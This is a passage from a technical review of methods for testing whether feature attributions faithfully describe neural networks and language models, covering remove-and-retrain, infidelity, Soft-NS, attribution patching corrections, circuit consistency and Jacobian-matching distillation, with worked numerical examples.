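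Hooker and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed remove-and-retrain (ROAR) to separate the effect of losing information from the effect of an unfamiliar input. Researchers rank the pixels of every image by attribution, replace a fixed share of the highest-ranked ones, and train a new network on the altered images. Because the new network trains on altered images, such images are not off-distribution for it. If its accuracy falls well below that of a network trained on images with random pixels removed, the attribution found pixels that carried information about the class. Hooker and colleagues repeated the training five times for each method and share. In a check on artificial data, accuracy did not fall until removal reached 75% and began to include informative features.

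However, the test measures the retrained network rather than the one people want to explain. Suppose again that x₂ is always twice x₁ and the original network computes 4x₁. An attribution that gives all the credit to x₁ is correct. But when researchers remove x₁ and retrain, the new network can compute 2x₂ and lose no accuracy, so the correct attribution gets the worst possible score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy might not fall until every feature in a redundant set has been removed.

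Neighbouring pixels are partly redundant too, which gives smooth maps an advantage. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), retrained CIFAR-10 networks kept their original accuracy until 70% of the pixels were removed when integrated gradients, guided backpropagation or DeepSHAP chose which ones to remove. Grad-CAM's coarse maps did much better. The researchers suspected that smoothness was helping, so they blurred their own method's maps, and its score rose to about Grad-CAM's level. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) later reported a persistent blurriness bias in ROAR and in a related test called ROAD.

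A likely reason is that a network can guess scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, but not the contents of a missing patch. The poor results for integrated gradients may therefore reflect how speckled its maps are rather than how badly they describe the network. The pattern of missing pixels can also reveal the label. Deleting exactly the pixels of a handwritten 3 leaves a hole in the shape of a 3, which a new network can learn to recognise.

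### Infidelity

Deletion tests mostly use the order of the scores. Infidelity, the mean squared error in the output changes that an attribution φ predicts, also tests their sizes:

INFD = E[(φ · I − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

Here I is the amount subtracted from the input, drawn at random from a distribution the researcher chooses, and E is the average over the draws. Lower values are better.

The infidelity formula multiplies attribution scores by the change in the input, so it treats them as slopes. Researchers who don't first convert contributions to slopes penalise a method for its units. For example, when the input to the one-ReLU function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) is always reduced by I = 2 from x = 2, the output falls by 1. The gradient at x = 2 is 0, which implies no fall, so its infidelity is 1. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 correctly gives x a contribution of 1, but the formula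 multiplies this by 2 to get a predicted fall of 2, so its infidelity is also 1. Dividing the contribution by the distance of 2 gives an average slope of ½ and an infidelity of 0.

The distribution of I matters as much as the attribution. Sarpong and Commey give the scores that minimise infidelity:

φ\* = E[I Iᵀ]⁻¹ E[I (f(x) − f(x − I))]

φ\* is the least-squares solution for a linear model of the changes in output. If I is 0.1 half the time and 2 the other half, φ\* is 0.499 in the one-ReLU example. It predicts the effect of the large input change almost perfectly, but it predicts a fall of 0.05 for the small one, which has no effect on the output. The large change dominates because the formula squares the errors.

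A researcher can get the best possible infidelity score by fitting a linear surrogate to the perturbations used in the test. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* similarly optimises the areas under the insertion and deletion curves directly. Good scores then partly reflect this optimisation, so perturbations that weren't used in the fitting provide better evidence. The paper does evaluate its attributions with two kinds of perturbation, because earlier work had found the curves sensitive to such choices.

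*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives an example in which infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each favour a different attribution. The model has four features and outputs 20. Removing each feature by itself lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use only the two highest-scoring features.

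| Attribution | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The attribution that exactly matches the effects of removing each of the four features separately ranks last on the other two measures. The model combines features 3 and 4, so removing both lowers the output by 19, although their separate effects are only 2 and 1.

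Shanklin and colleagues argue that the general idea of faithfulness doesn't specify what an attribution claims about the model, which comparisons test that claim, or how to combine the results, so people have to justify those choices for each use. They argue that this problem involves no measurement error. They examine the notices in which US lenders must give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. They found that even with the legal rules as a guide, some choices in one bank's proposed procedure had no clear justification.

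### Planting features of known importance

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by designing a task where they know what the network has to use. In the two-object pictures, the map for a network that names the digit should highlight the digit and ignore the shape. It's worth first checking that swapping the shape doesn't change the output, since a network may learn an unintended shortcut.

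Ordinary photographs don't offer this control. Researchers often check whether a map falls inside a box a person drew around the object, but Sarpong and Commey warn that this check confuses faithfulness with plausibility.

A planted feature shows where the evidence is, but not how much credit each part of it should get. If the network recognises a digit from a single stroke, a map of that stroke is more faithful than a map of the whole digit, even though it covers less of the planted object. The right scores still depend on which change to the input people want to know about.

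### Scores that decide how many words remain

Some newer tests for language models avoid choosing a cut-off by treating each attribution score as a probability. In a test called Soft-NS, the program keeps word i with probability sᵢ and otherwise replaces its vector with zeros. It then measures the distance D between the model's next-token probabilities before and after. If D₀ is the distance when every word is gone, the score is

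Soft-NS = max(0, D₀ − D) / D₀

A high faithfulness score is meant to show that the attribution kept the words the model needed. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) found that it may only show that the attribution kept more words. The expected number of words kept is the sum of their attribution scores. Scores of (0.9, 0.8, 0.7) keep 2.4 words out of three on average, while (0.3, 0.2, 0.1) keep 0.6, although both rank the words in the same order.

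The effect was large for Llama-3.1-8B on IMDb film reviews. The table shows six of the eight methods that Huang and Chan compared, including their own, Grad-ELLM.

| Source of the scores | Words kept on average | Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random numbers | 80 | 0.132 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Plain gradient | 21 | 0.087 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |

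Random numbers came second because they kept the most words. Value zeroing, which measures the effect of blanking each word directly, came last.

Huang and Chan correct for this by raising every score to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a target π:

(1/m) Σᵢ sᵢ^α = π

Here m is the number of words. With π = 0.5, the scores (0.9, 0.8, 0.7) need α ≈ 3.28 and become (0.71, 0.48, 0.31). The scores (0.3, 0.2, 0.1) need α ≈ 0.42 and become (0.61, 0.51, 0.38). Both sets keep 1.5 words on average and still rank the words in the same order, but their results can differ because the first set separates the words more sharply. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the resulting curve.

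On the IMDb reviews, the correction moved random numbers from second place to last, and attention and value zeroing from the bottom two places to the top two. The order was the same for a second model, Mistral-7B, except that attention and value zeroing swapped places.

A matching correction to the soft version of comprehensiveness gave less reassuring results. Averaged over five datasets, random numbers beat attention and value zeroing on one of the two models, and beat plain gradients and gradient times input on the other. Grad-ELLM had the best average on both models, but Huang and Chan gave it an advantage by choosing its number of layers for each dataset and model after trying several settings on the same measures. The correction also doesn't fix the off-distribution problem, because the model still receives vectors of zeros.

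### Comparing with random words

A raw score is hard to interpret without knowing how well randomly chosen words would do. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, make this comparison the basis of the test. They keep the 20% of tokens with the highest attribution and calculate how much of the prediction survives:

retention = (s_kept − s_empty) / (s_full − s_empty)

One test measures how much of a model's prediction remains when only the words selected by an attribution are kept, then repeats the measurement for 50 random sets of the same number of words. The win rate is the share of random sets that retain less of the prediction than the selected words do, so 50% is chance. For example, suppose a model gives a film review a 0.78 probability of being positive. The probability is 0.72 with only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left and 0.50 with no words at all, so the two words retain 0.22 of the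 0.28 difference, or 79%. If that is more than 46 of the 50 random sets retain, the win rate is 92%. Deleting words also makes the text strange for the random sets, so the comparison cancels out this effect as long as the selected words and the random ones leave equally strange text.

Basu and Chakraborty tested gradients and attention on seven language models and four English tasks. In 18 of the 56 combinations, the win rate was below 50%, which they call anti-faithful. That label is too strong for most of these cases, because only two were below 40% and the confidence intervals they give as examples extend about 2 to 6 points either side. There is stronger evidence that the selected tokens were often little better than random ones, since 31 of the 56 win rates were between 40% and 60%.

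The result also depends on how the test removes words. Basu and Chakraborty repeated the test but replaced the words with text from other examples instead of deleting them. On e-SNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the win rate for attention in Llama-3.2 fell from 86.4% to 42.6%. On IMDb reviews, it rose from 71.3% to 91.8%. For Qwen-2.5 on e-SNLI, the two versions gave nearly the same win rate, 77.3% and 77.5%.

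They sensibly recommend reporting both versions and treating agreement as stronger evidence, but their own check of this advice is weak. It relies partly on four examples in which the gradient gave more weight to words such as "a" than to adjectives like "gorgeous". They considered these attributions unfaithful because the weights look wrong to people, which is a judgement of plausibility.

*ICE* also gives direct evidence that plausibility is a poor substitute for faithfulness. In e-SNLI, people have marked the words that justify each correct answer. Across three models and both attribution methods, the correlation between the attributions' overlap with those words and the win rate never exceeded 0.04 in absolute value. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that faithfulness and plausibility need separate tests.

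The evidence comes from a single dataset, and one of the models may not have been able to do the task. With the standard prompt, GPT-2 answered 31% of the e-SNLI questions correctly, about the same as guessing among three answers. Such a model might well ignore the words that people consider important. The correlation could be higher for models that solve the task much as people do.

### Equal scores for different explanations

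Attribution methods often disagree about the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between their explanations was below 0.5. Faithfulness tests cannot always resolve these disagreements, because several conflicting attributions can get the same score.

In Afifi's route-planning networks, plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT scored almost equally when tested on how often perturbing the customer ranked highest by each method changed the next stop. Their average scores over six networks were within 0.02 of one another, yet the methods emphasised different constraints. In the networks with an attention-based encoder, plain gradients gave about 60% of the attribution to vehicle capacity and customer demand. Integrated gradients gave the largest share, over 40%, to time windows, the periods when customers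 can receive deliveries. DeepLIFT put more weight on the state of the route so far.

The test could not detect this disagreement because it perturbs whole customers. To rank them, Afifi adds up the absolute scores of each customer's features. Suppose one attribution gives scores of 3 and 1 to the demands of two customers and zero to their time windows, while another gives the same scores to the time windows and zero to the demands. Both rank the first customer above the second, so they get the same test result even though one attributes the decision entirely to demand and the other entirely to time windows.

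Afifi calls the three methods equally faithful, but the result shows only that they are about equally good at finding influential customers. When Afifi retrained the attention-based networks from different random starting points, plain gradients picked the same dominant type of constraint in at least about 95% of comparisons. This consistency doesn't establish faithfulness, because a method can repeatedly emphasise a constraint that doesn't have the largest effect.

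Some of the disagreement may come from units. Measuring time windows in minutes instead of hours, and rescaling the network's weights to match, would divide the time-window gradients by 60 and shrink their share of the plain gradient map. The network's decisions would stay the same, and so would integrated gradients, which multiplies each gradient by a distance in the same units. Researchers could test which constraints matter for a particular kind of change by altering customers' demands while keeping the time windows fixed, then doing the reverse, and comparing how often the next stop changes.

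## Gradient attribution in large language models

A language model reads discrete tokens, so a gradient measures the effect of changes to its input that no text can produce. The model converts each token to a vector called an embedding, which has 4,096 entries in Llama-3.1-8B, and the gradient contains one slope for each entry. To get a single score for the token, researchers usually multiply each slope by the value of its entry and add up the products, a method called gradient times input.

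Suppose a token has the embedding (1, 1) and the output's gradient with respect to that embedding is (2, −1). Multiplying gradient by input gives the token a score of 2 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 1, which estimates how much the output would fall if the embedding were replaced with (0, 0). No token has that embedding. By the same linear estimate, replacing the token with a real one whose embedding is (0, 3) would change the output by about 2 × (−1) + (−1) × 2 = −4. Both replacements move the embedding far from its original value, so the gradient may predict their effects badly.

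A language model generates each token from both the prompt and its own earlier output. If it solves an arithmetic problem by first writing an intermediate result, the numbers in the prompt may affect the final answer mainly through that result. The gradient of the final answer with respect to the prompt omits this effect because it is computed with the intermediate text held fixed.

### Adding curvature to token scores

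*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) argues that gradients miss a token's influence where the output is locally flat, and that second derivatives can reveal it. This works for x² at x = 0, where the slope is 0 but the curvature is 2, but not for the paper's own example, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) at (0, 0). Raising x₁ to 2.1 raises the output to 0.1, yet the gradient and curvature at the starting point are both zero. Second derivatives can also miss influence in smooth functions. Softplus with β = 1 rises by 0.69 between z = −10 and z = 0, but an estimate from its slope and curvature at −10 predicts a rise of only 0.003.

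HETA does not rely on curvature alone. Its score for token i is

scoreᵢ = Mᵢ (½Sᵢ + ½Iᵢ)

Mᵢ is the token's share of the attention that reaches the predicted position, weighted by the size of the vectors that attention carries. Sᵢ measures curvature by multiplying the Hessian by random vectors of +1s and −1s and averaging the size of the result. Iᵢ directly measures the effect of removing the token, using the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before and after masking it. This requires a separate run for each token. All three terms are non-negative, so the score doesn't show whether a token made the prediction more or less likely.

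The most informative test compared each method's ranking of tokens with the drop in the correct token's log-probability after an intervention on the model's internal activations. On Llama-3.1-70B, the rank correlation was 0.75 for HETA and 0.40 for plain gradients. Curvature seems to have contributed least to HETA's performance. In a related test averaged over four models, HETA ranked a relevant token among its top five 86% of the time, compared with 77% without the curvature term, 73% without the masking term and 70% without the attention term.

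Some of the other results are hard to interpret. One test scales the total attribution to 1, then subtracts the attribution on an irrelevant passage from the attribution on the relevant one. The difference cannot exceed 1, but Pramanik and colleagues report scores of up to 5.10. HETA also has a large lead on Soft-NS, but Huang and Chan found that this metric can give an attribution a higher score merely for keeping more words.

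### Tracing influence through generated text

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) proposes CAGE, a method that counts influence that passes through the model's earlier output. It starts with any attribution method that scores how much each earlier token or sentence contributed to a later one. CAGE replaces negative scores with zero and rescales the rest so the influences on each generated sentence add up to 1. It then multiplies the influences along each path from the prompt to the answer and adds up the products.

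Suppose a prompt contains sentences A and B. The model writes an intermediate step that depends entirely on A, then an answer that depends 80% on this step and 20% on B. Earlier methods count only direct influence from the prompt, so they give B all the credit for the answer. CAGE gives A 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 and B 0.2. If W is the matrix of direct influences, the total influence is

W + W² + W³ + … = W(I − W)⁻¹

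where I is the identity matrix and the k-th power covers paths with k steps. The sum is finite because each token can influence only later ones.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In deletion tests on whole sentences of the prompt, CAGE beat direct attribution in all 80 comparisons in the main results, by an average of 16% on maths problems and 11% on two other datasets.

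CAGE's largest average gain, 40%, comes from a weaker test. This test adds irrelevant sentences to maths problems and counts how many of the relevant sentences receive between half and one and a half times an equal share of the attribution, where an equal share is the total divided among the relevant sentences. With three relevant sentences and two irrelevant ones, an equal share is 1/3, so the accepted range is 1/6 to 1/2. An attribution that gave all five sentences 1/5 would get a perfect score without distinguishing between them. Some of CAGE's gain may therefore come from spreading attribution more evenly. The test also assumes that the model used every relevant sentence about equally. When CAGE started from integrated gradients, this score rose on two models and fell slightly on the other two.

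Discarding negative scores has a drawback too, because a sentence that made the answer less likely gets no attribution. Walker and Ewetz discarded them because negative values can cancel out or flip sign repeatedly along a path, and allowing them made the results substantially worse.

### Activation patching and its gradient estimate

Researchers use activation patching to find out which internal components a model relies on. They run the model on two contrasting prompts, replace one component's activation in the first run with its value from the second, and measure the change in output. A common test prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The contrasting prompt swaps one of the names. One component they can patch is an attention head, which moves information between positions. If patching a head sharply lowers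 the logit of "Mary" relative to "John", that head matters for choosing the name.

Each patch needs its own forward pass. That is manageable for the 144 attention heads of the smallest GPT-2 model, but Gemma-2-9B has about 602,000 MLP neurons. Patching each neuron separately on 100 prompts would take about 60 million forward passes.

Attribution patching estimates all these effects together. Let M(a) be the output as a function of one component's activation a, and let δ be the change that the patch makes to a. The true effect and its first-order estimate are

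Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

Δ̂ = ∇M(a) · δ

Two forward passes, one for each prompt, give δ for every component, and one backward pass gives every slope. For M(a) = a² with a = 1 and δ = 1, the true effect is 4 − 1 = 3. The slope at a = 1 is 2, so the estimate is 2. The second-order estimate adds a term for curvature:

Δ ≈ ∇M(a) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

where H is the Hessian of M. Here H = 2, so the extra term is 1 and the estimate is exactly 3.

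Early measurements of attribution patching showed large errors. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), its estimates of the effects of connections between components explained only 27% of the variance in the true effects. The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531, which the paper takes as a sign that attribution patching overstates effects about twofold. But an R² of 0.27 means a correlation of 0.52, and two sets of scores with that correlation and equal spread would give a slope of 0.52. Scatter alone could therefore explain the slope, even if attribution patching doesn't generally overstate effects.

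### Softmax and altered backward passes

Attention is one source of error. An attention head computes a score for each earlier position, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and returns a weighted average of the values at those positions. Suppose two positions have scores of 5 and 0 and values of 1 and 0, so the output is 0.993. The slope with respect to the first score is only 0.007. From this slope, the estimated drop in output when the score falls by 10 is 0.07, but the true drop is 0.987. AtP\*, a variant of attribution patching, changes the backward pass through the softmax to estimate such large changes more accurately.

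Edin, Csordás and colleagues (2025), in *GIM*, address a different problem, which they call attention self-repair. In their example, three positions have weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0. Removing either of the first two positions leaves the output at 1, because the softmax shifts the weight to the other. Removing both lowers the output to 0. The gradient for the score aⱼ is

∂o/∂aⱼ = sⱼ (vⱼ − o)

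where sⱼ is the weight, vⱼ the value and o the output. It is zero for both positions because their values equal the output.

The gradient correctly predicts the effect of removing either position alone. GIM instead aims to give credit to components that matter jointly, using three changes to the backward pass:

- It recomputes the softmax at a temperature of 2, which spreads the weights more evenly. If the three scores are 5, 5 and 0, this raises the gradient for the first from 0.0017 to about 0.019, apart from a constant factor.
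- It treats the scale factor in layer normalisation (LayerNorm), which keeps activations at a similar size, as a constant.
- It halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two variables together.

Edin and colleagues report that GIM was more faithful than other gradient methods on seven models and six datasets. They measured faithfulness by comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which remove several features together and so give higher scores to methods that credit features for their joint effects. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports that GIM was significantly worse than plain attribution patching at estimating the effects of patching single attention heads in 12 of 13 comparisons. These results are compatible because the tests measure the effects of different interventions.

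Relevance patching (RelP) also changes the backward pass. It replaces the gradient with a signal from layer-wise relevance propagation, a family of rules designed to preserve the total attribution from one layer to the next. Edin and colleagues adopted two rules from earlier work in this family, one of which halves the gradient at a product. If y = uv with u = 2 and v = 3, gradient times input gives each factor 6, for a total of 12, although y is only 6. Halving the gradient gives each factor 3, which restores the total. But setting either factor to zero would lower y by 6, so the halved values no longer predict the effect of a single patch.

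The other rule treats a vector's length as a constant during normalisation. For example, dividing the vector (3, 4) by its length of 5 gives a first entry of 0.6. For this output, gradient times input gives the two original entries scores of 0.384 and −0.384, which sum to zero. With the rule, the scores are 0.6 and 0, which sum to the output. However, the rule ignores any change that a patch makes to the length.

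In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed layer normalisation from all four sizes of GPT-2. They replaced each LayerNorm's varying scale with a constant, one layer at a time, and fine-tuned the model after each replacement. On a filtered test set, the models' loss rose by only 0.03 to 0.10. The removal made direct logit attribution, which estimates what a component adds directly to the logits, exact in the smallest model, where the average error had been 49%. But it did not make attribution patching significantly more accurate. In GPT-2, at least, most of that method's error must come from sources other than normalisation, such as the attention softmax and the MLP layers.

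### Correcting the estimate with second derivatives

Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to a patch, rather than to curvature at the patched component. If the component computes f(a) and the later layers compute g, the output is M(a) = g(f(a)) and its second derivative is

M″ = g″(f) · f′² + g′(f) · f″

A correction that uses only a component's own curvature, f″, misses the curvature added by the function g that follows it. For example, if f(a) = a and g(u) = u², the component has no curvature, but the output g(f(a)) = a² has a curvature of 2. In three families of models, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). A correction based on local curvature gave errors above 750%, far worse than no correction.

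Zhang and Wang compute the missing second-order term without the full Hessian. They differentiate δ · ∇M, much as Dombrowski and colleagues did with random vectors, to get the Hessian-vector product Hδ, which they then multiply by ½δ. The procedure takes one forward and two backward passes, about three times the compute of a single backward pass.

The same term gives a reliability score for the original estimate:

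R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|Δ̂|)

In the a² example, R = 2/(2 × 2) = 0.5, which is exactly the error divided by the estimate. In general, R leaves out third-order and higher terms. Zhang and Wang tested R on 3,600 attention heads and neurons from Pythia-410M, using R > 0.3 to flag estimates with errors above 50%. This threshold caught 89% of those estimates, but only 36% of the estimates it flagged had errors that large.

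A single correction can overshoot when a patch is large, so Zhang and Wang also divide the patch into K smaller steps and correct each one. For M(a) = a³ with a = 1 and δ = 1, the true effect is 7. The first-order estimate is 3 and the second-order estimate is 6. With two steps, the second-order estimate is 2.25 + 4.5 = 6.75, which reduces the error from 1 to 0.25. In general, the bound on this error shrinks in proportion to 1/K².

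The table shows errors, as a percentage of the range of true effects, for the five attention heads with the largest true effects. The name task is the one about Mary and John. In the year task, the model gives a plausible end date for a war, and in the fact task, it completes factual statements.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients |
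|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, years | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% | not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | not run |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% | not run |

On the name task in Llama-3.1-8B, five steps reduced the error by 82%, the best result on a larger model, and one step reduced it by 57%. On Pythia-410M, however, one step more than doubled the error. The correction also did little for factual statements. Going from one step to five should shrink the bound on the remaining error 25-fold, but on Llama-3.1-8B the error fell only from 50.5% to 48.7%. Smooth curvature therefore does not seem to be the main cause of error on that task.

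More accurate estimates can change which components researchers identify as important. In GPT-2, one attention head known to detect repeated names ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect more than fourfold. Correcting the estimates moved it up to 12th. The corrected estimates also gave the same top 20 heads as activation patching, though not in the same order, whereas attribution patching had missed one.

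### The cost of corrections at scale

Zhang and Wang estimate that integrated gradients with ten points per head would take about 25 GPU-days per task on models with 8 billion or more parameters, while the one-step correction takes 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours. The number of passes does not explain such a large gap. By their count, ten-point integrated gradients and the five-step correction both require ten backward passes per head, yet they ran the five-step correction on these models and called integrated gradients infeasible.

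Exact patching is also a serious alternative to correcting the estimates from attribution patching. Attribution patching covers every component with one backward pass, but the correction needs a separate Hessian-vector product for each component. Correcting the estimate for one head takes a forward pass and two backward passes, while patching that head takes a single forward pass and gives the exact effect.

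Correcting only the components with high reliability scores captured 97% of the improvement with 28% of the compute in GPT-2. But the score contains the second-order term, so computing it for a component already involves the computation needed for the one-step correction. The score is more useful for deciding which components should get a multi-step correction or an exact patch.

In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) use exact patches to improve the estimates for other components as well. They noticed that the errors on a single prompt often have the same sign. If exact patches of a small sample show that the estimates are too low by a median of 0.03, adding 0.03 to every unmeasured estimate should bring most of them closer to their exact values. They use the remaining exact patches on the components with the largest estimates.

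With 256 exact patches per MLP layer, the method reduced the average error on Gemma-2-9B by 17% to 26%, compared with spending the same time only on patching the components with the largest estimates. On Qwen3-32B, where 256 patches cover 1% of the neurons in a layer, it reduced the error by 14% to 18%. On 30 Gemma prompts, it also had lower error than the Hessian-vector corrections and integrated gradients. The sample has to be representative, because the error nearly doubled on two of the three Gemma tasks when Zhang and colleagues instead took the median error from the components with the largest estimates.

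Both approaches found nearly all of the ten most important neurons in Gemma, so the correction adds little for researchers who want only a short list of the top neurons. It is more useful for estimating the many smaller effects.

Zhang and colleagues also used errors measured on earlier prompts to correct estimates of a component's average effect on new prompts. For factual statements, the correction reduced the error by 75% to 79% without any exact patches on the new prompts. On the name task in Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the error by 52%, probably because the earlier measurements had favoured heads with large estimates and so misrepresented those heads' average errors.

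### How consistent and specific the circuits are

Researchers use these scores to find circuits, small sets of connected components that are responsible for a behaviour. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tested whether a task's circuit stays the same across examples and whether it differs from other tasks' circuits. The study used six tasks, including addition, the name task and science questions, and five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. It scored the components with RelP and with EAP-IG, a form of attribution patching that averages the gradient along a path between the two contrasting inputs.

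Each task's circuit consisted of the components that scored in the top 10% on at least half of the task's 1,000 examples. When the components were attention heads and whole MLP layers, the circuits were consistent. The circuit covered a median of 88.6% of the top 10% of components for an individual example with EAP-IG, and 78.4% with RelP. When the components were individual MLP neurons, the figures were only 3.9% and 4.5%.

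The consistent circuits were not specific to their tasks. Li and Subramani set the activations in each circuit to zero and measured the fall in accuracy. With EAP-IG, disabling a task's own circuit of heads and layers reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit. With RelP, the difference was 5.4 points. The circuits shared many MLP layers, which made up more than 93% of the EAP-IG circuits in the two Gemma models. Disabling such large parts of a network can damage almost any ability, so it reveals little about how the model performs a particular task.

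Circuits of individual neurons were much more task-specific. Disabling a task's own neurons hurt performance on that task far more than disabling another task's neurons did, even though few of the selected neurons recurred across examples. Researchers therefore have to choose between a stable description that applies to almost every task and a specific one that omits most of the neurons the method selected for each example.

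The circuits also depended heavily on the attribution method. For the same task, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits of heads and layers shared only 23% of their combined components, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks shared 56%. Li and Subramani did not use exact patching to find the circuits, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from estimation errors and how much from the different ways the methods divide credit. More accurate estimates of single patches would not necessarily make the circuits more task-specific, because an MLP layer can have a large effect on every task.

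### Larger models, long contexts and mixtures of experts

Among these studies, the largest model used for token attribution was Llama-3.1-70B, and Pramanik and colleagues computed its curvature only in the last six layers. For attribution to internal components, Zhang and Wang used models with up to 9 billion parameters, and Zhang and colleagues used models with up to 32 billion. None of the studies included a frontier model. Outside researchers cannot compute gradients for models whose developers keep the weights private, so only the developers or people they give access to could run such tests.

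The texts were also short by current standards. HETA's longest inputs had 2,048 tokens, and the faster versions split them into overlapping windows of 512 tokens, so they can miss interactions between distant passages. Processing 1,000 inputs of this length took 1,230 seconds with the full method and 580 seconds with the best compromise between speed and quality. Exact patching requires many more runs when researchers want to know where in a text a component matters. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so patching each one separately at every position of a 100,000-token document would take about 100 million runs.

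None of these studies tested a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. A patch could change which sub-networks the router selects, making the output jump. Neither the gradient nor the Hessian at the original activation would predict this jump. Zhang and Wang's error bounds would not apply either, because the bounds require the output to change smoothly throughout the patch.

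## Training a student network to match its teacher's gradients

Many different students can match a teacher's outputs at the training inputs. If the teacher computes x² and the only training input is x = 1, the students 1, x, x³ and 2x − 1 all return the correct output. Jacobian matching rules out the first three, because only the last has the teacher's slope of 2 at x = 1.

Knowing the teacher's slopes as well as its values gives the student a lot of extra information. A cubic polynomial has four coefficients, so it can be determined from its values at four points or from its values and slopes at two. For each output, a network with d input features gets one value and d slopes from each training point. Arguments of this kind led Czarnecki, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *Sobolev Training for Neural Networks*, to propose training on derivatives as well as values. But they also proved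 that for any values and gradients chosen at a finite set of points, some ReLU network fits them. A student can therefore match its teacher's values and gradients at every training point and still differ from it elsewhere.

The gap matters when people use a student's gradients in place of the teacher's. Meidler, Tolkowsky and Zuk (2026), in *Inverse Design for Conditional Distribution Matching*, do this with fast distilled image generators because backpropagating through the slow original takes too much memory. Their error bound needs a separate term for the mismatch between the two networks' Jacobians, and they note that no existing convergence result bounds this mismatch.

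### Deriving the gradient penalty from noise

Srinivas and Fleuret derived Jacobian matching from ordinary distillation with noise added to the inputs. Let D(x) = T(x) − S(x) be the gap between the outputs of the teacher T and the student S, and let ξ be Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance σ² in each input feature. For small noise, the first-order Taylor approximation gives

D(x + ξ) ≈ D(x) + ∇D(x) · ξ

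Squaring this and averaging over the noise removes the cross term, because the noise averages zero:

E[D(x + ξ)²] ≈ D(x)² + σ²‖∇D(x)‖²

The first term is the usual distillation loss, and the second penalises the difference between the student's and teacher's gradients. For networks with several outputs, summing the losses over the outputs makes the second term penalise the difference between the two networks' full Jacobians.

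For the teacher x² and the constant student 1 at x = 1, the output loss is 0 and the slopes differ by 2. With σ = 0.1, the gradient penalty is 0.01 × 2² = 0.04. The exact noisy loss is the average of (2ξ + ξ²)² over the noise ξ, which is 4σ² + 3σ⁴ = 0.0403, so the approximation is within 1% here.

It is less good when the outputs differ. A second-order expansion contains another term of the same size as the penalty:

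E[D(x + ξ)²] = D² + σ²‖∇D‖² + σ² D · tr(∇²D) + terms in σ⁴

The extra term is the gap in output multiplied by the gap in curvature. It vanishes if the outputs match, as in the example, or if the curvatures match, as they do when both functions are locally linear. If the constant student returns 0 instead of 1, the derivation by Srinivas and Fleuret gives a noisy loss of 1.04, but the exact value is 1.0603. The missing term, 0.01 × 1 × 2 = 0.02, accounts for nearly all of the difference and is half as large as the gradient penalty. Training on noisy inputs and matching Jacobians therefore differ most early in training, when the outputs are still far apart.

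Srinivas and Fleuret say that the error is zero for piecewise-linear networks, but this holds only if the noise stays within one linear piece. A CIFAR image has 3,072 values, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each has a typical length of about 5.5 and may cross many borders between pieces.

They also give a version for cross-entropy, the usual loss for probabilities. Its gradient term is

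−σ² Σᵢ ∇Tᵢ · ∇Sᵢ / Sᵢ

where Tᵢ and Sᵢ are the two networks' probabilities for class i. A student could lower this term without limit by making its slopes ever steeper in the teacher's direction. The second-order expansion supplies a term that prevents this, ½σ² Σᵢ Tᵢ‖∇Sᵢ‖²/Sᵢ², and the minimum is then where the gradients of the log-probabilities agree. The omission may partly explain why Srinivas and Fleuret found the cross-entropy penalties unstable. They used squared error for their distillation experiments.

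### Whether noise matches gradients in practice

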